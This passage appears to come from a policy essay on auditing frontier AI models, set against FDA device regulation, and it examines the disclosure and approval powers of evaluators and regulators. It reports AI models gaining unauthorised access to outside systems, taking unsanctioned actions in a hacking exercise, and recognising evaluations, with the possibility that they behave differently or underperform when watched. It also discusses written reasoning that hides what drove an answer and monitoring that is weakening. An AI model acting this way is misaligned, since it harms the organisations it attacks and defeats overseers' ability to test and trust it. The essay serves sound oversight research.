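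A clean result still has some value, and Kaur shows how much. A benchmark of about 500 prompts is good enough for common harms but nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to fail 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. If the model then passes 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead one failure in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

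One way to get more from fewer trials is to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often. They sample from the altered version and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered version. If the altered version writes harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's rate is about 0.01%. On five fairly small open models, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

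The other way is to choose tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a skilled attack breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as reassuring as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response in a benchmark that rarely triggers the harm. If an attack breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence of safety. But testers must first establish those percentages, and to do that they need models they already know are unsafe.

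### Why "representative" is the weak word

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, and no number of trials can make up for it if they don't.

Suppose a model fails in 10% of tasks of one unusual kind, which make up one task in 10,000, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A representative sample of 3 million tasks would contain about 300 of the unusual ones and about 30 failures. But if the auditor didn't think of that kind of task, the test set would contain none of them, and the model could pass all 3 million. The auditor would then certify a failure rate below one in a million, although the true rate is one in 100,000.

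Failures seem to cluster in particular settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents occurred in security tests built by the same partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

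The rate was much higher in a different test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In both cases the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for general release. Neither four in 481 million nor 9 in 43 is the failure rate in ordinary use, and neither figure could have been worked out from the other.

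N in the formula above also has to be a count of independent trials, and published results often report something else. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases in which developers reported no failures or almost none. One OpenAI figure is the number of repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure is the number of tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither can be used as N. A thousand runs of one task may show how the model handles that task, but they are a sample of one from the range of tasks it will be given.

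Asking many questions once each has the opposite weakness, because it can miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With one answer per request, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

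In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the riskiest queries in a test to predict how a model will behave on up to 1,000 times as many queries. A test of 3,000 queries could therefore give a useful forecast for 3 million. But the forecast presumably works only if the later queries come from the same sort of people as the earlier ones, so the original problem remains.

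### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models can often tell a test from ordinary use, which an ECG program can't do. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure comes from a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such results as part of a wider trend in which several properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening.

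*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can distinguish evaluations from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above chance, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families tested. The study didn't measure how often models consider the question unprompted or whether doing so changes their behavior.

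That last question matters most, and the evidence on it is poor. In earlier tests, AISI found that two Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Anthropic has examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs of the same effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the company's published assessment, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

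A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or do worse on purpose to hide an ability. It might also behave worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Auditors therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour as play-acting or take good behaviour at face value. They could correct for the effect of testing if it always improved behaviour by the same amount, but they have no such figure.

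Some narrower claims can still be tested. Researchers can build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write another, which resembles shadow deployment in a hospital. These tests are more realistic for single replies than for long tasks, where each step depends on the one before. Auditors can also test a claim about the model's surroundings, such as that it cannot reach the internet. That claim doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but somebody has to check the connection, as Anthropic's four incidents show.

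### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

If testing can't show how a model behaves when it infers that it is unobserved, an explanation of its behaviour might. The most readily available explanation is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Like a heat map, it is useful as audit evidence only if it faithfully reflects what the model used to produce its answer.

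Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B with the hint and back again without it, the hint caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Other researchers change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the model probably wasn't using the reasoning.

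Models trained to reason produce more faithful written reasoning than those that aren't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to get the answer. This makes sense, because a model that needs to work out a long sum in writing has to write down the steps, whereas it can use a hint without writing anything.

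Unfortunately, models need to write out their reasoning less and less. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Auditors who rely on written reasoning because models need it for hard tasks should expect fewer tasks to require it.

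### Auditors and planted flaws

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by reading a model's internal activity instead of its words. Testing whether this works requires a reference standard, so they plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor can find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI auditor could identify behaviours planted in 56 other models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to admit it. The auditor could always chat with the target, and in each version of the experiment it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right.

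| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many texts for the target to complete | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool didn't examine the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets. For models that were trained on documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on examples of the behaviour. Auditors sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool or couldn't separate it from noise, so better auditors might do better with the same tools.

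Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to see. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the names "max" and "min" in a short piece of code misled a model called Gemma. It misread the code in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b".

The researchers collected many experiments like this and tested whether a second model could predict which edits would change the behaviour. They gave it the transcript, either alone or with one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted flaws in earlier work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted flaw shows up as something foreign, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake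 is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools' outputs included both that part and the behaviour, but one tool's output linked them causally in only 0.6% of the cases where a causal link existed.

### The four tests for explanations

FDA scientists proposed testing heat maps for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, and both kinds of explanation above can take the same tests.

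| Test | Written reasoning | Readings of internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Doubtful | Depends on the model and how its developer trained it |
| Plausibility | High | Often high |
| Fidelity | Partial, and better on tasks that need written steps | Mostly unknown |
| Usefulness | Uneven | Some help with planted flaws, none shown for natural ones |

Written reasoning does badly on consistency because trivial changes to the prompt can alter it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that change their answer when someone reorders the options, then write a logical-sounding argument for the new one. It also describes models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the text. Both kinds of account read well, so they would pass a plausibility test. Written reasoning can also fall short on usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in reasoning models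 whose causes were hard to predict even with access to the reasoning.

Fidelity is the main difficulty for interpretability. Lago and colleagues could check heat maps against synthetic scans in which they had placed the lesions. Nobody has a similar check for the 43% figure from Mythos 5.2, because there is no independent way to establish when an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected a choice.

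### Two readings of interpretability

On an optimistic reading, the field already has what it needs to improve. Planted flaws give researchers a score they can work to raise. Interpretability also allows an experiment that no behavioural test can match. Several groups have found the internal activity that corresponds to a model's awareness of being tested, and suppressing or strengthening it changed safety-relevant behaviour. In principle, an auditor could suppress this activity and run the test again, which would partly restore the assumption that the model behaves the same when tested as in use.

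Sceptics can argue that these tools work best where auditors need them least. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour, and judged that a language model could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Simple experiments may also work better. Editing prompts until the cause of one behaviour becomes clear costs about $1 to $2 and requires no access to the model's internals. Optimists can fairly reply that editing prompts doesn't work when the cause isn't in the prompt, as with a suspicion the model doesn't state. The negative result also comes from fairly small models, and from tools that could read the models' activity but not change it.

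I think the sceptics are right to doubt current interpretability tools as evidence of safety, and the optimists are right that the tools can provide leads. If a tool suggests that a model has a hidden loyalty, the auditor can design an experiment to check. If it suggests nothing, the auditor has no lead to check, and how strongly that result supports safety depends on how often the method misses real flaws.

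In AuditBench, the best auditing method found 58% of the planted flaws. For a rough estimate of what this means in practice, suppose an auditor uses that method and half of all models have a hidden flaw. Assume, generously, that the method never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a flaw falls from 50% to about 30%. It falls by less if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones.

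## Access, disclosure, incident reporting and approval for frontier models

An audit that finds no flaws is more convincing if the auditor could look everywhere a flaw might be. Medical device regulators have the legal power to do so. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have only the access that developers agree to give them. The EU's AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has more access than these evaluators but less than a device regulator.

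| Power | FDA, over a device maker | Outside evaluators of frontier models | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| See confidential files | Yes, and it can inspect factories | By agreement with the developer | Yes, and it can demand access to the model |
| Set tests in advance | Special controls and authorized change plans | Own tests, within an agreed scope | General legal standard; the developer sets its own risk limits |
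| Be told of changes | New submission or authorized plan | No general right | Updated reports from companies that signed the code of practice |
| Receive incident reports | Yes | No general right | Yes |
| Refuse or withdraw permission | Yes | No | No approval before release, but it can seek withdrawal afterwards |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. FDA handles a manufacturer's confidential file in much the same way.

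The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of these, Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the other two.

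| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
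| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

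Access also doesn't make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, it has close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Europe's notified bodies have the same conflict of interest, because manufacturers pay them, but they need government authorisation and can lose it.

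### What the withheld evidence changed

METR's October review shows how much confidential evidence can matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older and stricter terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions.

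They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

FDA accepted a similar argument for ContaCT, which can do little harm because radiologists still read every scan. That argument holds as long as Viz.ai keeps the product's role narrow. But the argument that a model is too limited to do much harm gets weaker as models become more capable, and the developer then has to rely on its safeguards.

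Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring, one of those safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was more thorough but more heavily redacted. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

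METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's readers have one advantage over readers of FDA's summaries, because METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. When an FDA summary omits a sample size, nobody outside the agency can tell whether FDA withheld the number or never had it.

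METR can't require a developer to fix a weak argument about risk before using a model. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. FDA, by contrast, can keep a device off the market until the manufacturer addresses its objections.

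### Tests, changes and incidents

FDA sets special controls for a whole device type, and a manufacturer can't change them by itself. FDA also authorizes the acceptance criteria in a change control plan before the manufacturer retrains a model. Frontier developers mostly write their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the company's policy, including updated thresholds for AI that automates research and for biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for these updates.

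Evaluators often learned of a new model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A frontier model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Device law has less trouble with this because an unfinished stroke program does no harm until someone uses it on patients, and studies on patients have their own rules.

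To learn about incidents, the public has relied heavily on what developers and testers chose to disclose. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. Anthropic published its own assessment in October, alongside an independent report.

Anthropic's four other incidents show why a reporting deadline isn't enough. The company disclosed three of them in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have made no difference during those seven months, but having to give files to an outsider led Anthropic to discover this one.

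Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a model that breaks into a company's computers and hurts nobody.

### What the EU requires

One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives for regulating AI is that people often can't tell why a system reached a particular decision. For general-purpose models, however, the Act relies on documentation and testing and doesn't require developers to explain individual outputs.

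The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
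- protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before release, so the Commission is more like an authority policing products already on sale than like FDA reviewing a PMA.

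A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. If they change a model in a way that undermines the report's conclusions, they must repeat the risk assessment before releasing the change. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

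The code calls for independent outside evaluation but exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one already assessed. This exemption resembles the 510(k) route and could have the same weakness if each model's exemption relies on the model before it.

### The American accord and the bills

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but no date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

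Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Approval before release | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes, through licensing | Independent verification organisations |
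| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government standards, and the government can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No licence | Independent verification organisations |

MONITOR comes closest to device approval. It would combine FDA-style permission with private verifiers similar to Europe's notified bodies. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already seek the government's agreement even though no statute requires it.

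SAFE is the only one of the three that would embed government evaluators. They would test models before a company uses them internally and again before release, so the bill covers the period that Apollo worries about. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

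FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original version, introduced in July, relied on audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and a developer's duties depended on its size. Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that Anthropic's own draft bill is even weaker and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

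A separate bill, which deals only with withdrawal, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Such an order wouldn't work for a model that its developer has published for download.

### Should there be an FDA for AI?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), written before today's chatbots existed, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective.

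The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, based its proposals for foundation models in *Safe before sale* (2023) on FDA's treatment of the highest-risk devices. It recommended that developers be required to prove safety at several points and that regulators be able to see the evidence directly. The AI Now Institute, an American research body, drew on FDA more selectively in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It stressed that control over market entry gives FDA its leverage and makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. It also asked what the equivalent of efficacy would be for AI, since AI companies often assume their products' benefits without demonstrating them.

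Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and many different parties build and modify a system. They recommend that governments first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

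Among the objections that concern the regulator more than the product, cost is probably the least serious for large developers. FDA's standard fee for a premarket approval application was about $540,000 in fiscal 2025. The required studies cost far more, but the fee is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Both costs would burden a small developer, so requiring approval could protect the biggest companies from competition.

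Delay is a harder problem. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered, though that includes the time Anthropic took to write the report. A three-month wait would be tolerable for a new insulin pump, but it could span a whole generation of models. Supporters of such reviews can answer that the delay is a reason to start them during training, as embedded evaluators do.

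Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a risk with or without an approval requirement. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends mandatory fees, so that a company can't reward a lenient reviewer or stop paying a strict one. The FDA already charges such fees, and critics still accuse it of being too close to industry. But the present arrangement for frontier models is worse in this respect, because developers choose their evaluators and decide what the evaluators may see.

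The shortage of experts affects every version of the idea. A statute can give an official the right to read a training log, but not the ability to understand it. The people who can understand it mostly work at AI companies or in the small circle of groups like METR, which is partly why Gyges finds the two sides too close. Hiring them into government would help with authority and funding, but it wouldn't immediately change their social ties.

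The strongest argument for requiring approval is that it gives regulators access, because a company that needs permission has to produce evidence and answer questions about it. It is less clear what approval would mean, since a frontier model has no intended use. A regulator that had to approve whole models every few months, rather than just specific claims about them, might end up clearing each one because it is similar to the last, as FDA does with most AI devices.

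### A change notice, worked through

Suppose a law borrowed FDA's change control plan for frontier models. Before first using a model for real work, inside the company or outside, the developer would file a plan that sorts future changes into three groups:

| Change | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| New colours or menus in the app | Keeps a record |
| Further training, new tools, weaker safeguards | Notifies the regulator and repeats the agreed tests before use |
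| A newly trained base model, or a new role such as running research unsupervised | Applies for a new review |

An independent evaluator would keep the tests secret and compare each version with both the original and the previous one. Suppose one test counts how often the model takes actions it has no permission for. The original model did so in 1% of tasks, and the plan requires the upper end of an update's 95% confidence interval to stay below 1.5%. After further training, the model takes such actions in 22 of 2,000 tasks, or 1.1%. The upper end of the interval is about 1.7%, so the update doesn't pass. If the test instead used 5,000 tasks and the model did so in 55 of them, the rate would still be 1.1%, but the upper end would be about 1.4% and the developer could go ahead with the update.

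This would work reasonably well for ordinary updates and common failures, but not if the model recognises tests. Suppose the original model's true failure rate is 2%, but it recognises half the tests and always behaves well in those. Its measured failure rate is then 1%. After the update, the true rate is 3%, but the model recognises 80% of the tests, so the regulator's measured rate falls to 0.6% even though the model has become more dangerous in use.

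A plan also covers only changes that the developer expects. FDA can require a new submission when a manufacturer wants to claim a new ability, because the manufacturer decides what to claim. But a frontier model may gain an ability that nobody planned or tested for. Requiring a new review whenever broad benchmark scores jump could miss a dangerous skill that appears without much change in the average score.

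Dangerous changes can also occur outside the model. Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration error, and a developer can't give notice of a mistake it doesn't know it has made, so the law would also need someone to inspect the test environments.

Deciding when the duty should begin is also difficult. Starting it at first real use would leave out harm during training, but an earlier start would require a rule for choosing which versions of a model to test, because developers save many during training and fully re-testing each one would be impractical.

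FDA can seize a device if the manufacturer departs from its authorized plan. A regulator could fine a frontier developer or order it to switch off a model that runs on the developer's servers. But if the developer has published the model for download, anyone can retrain it without filing a notice, and a recall won't retrieve the copies.
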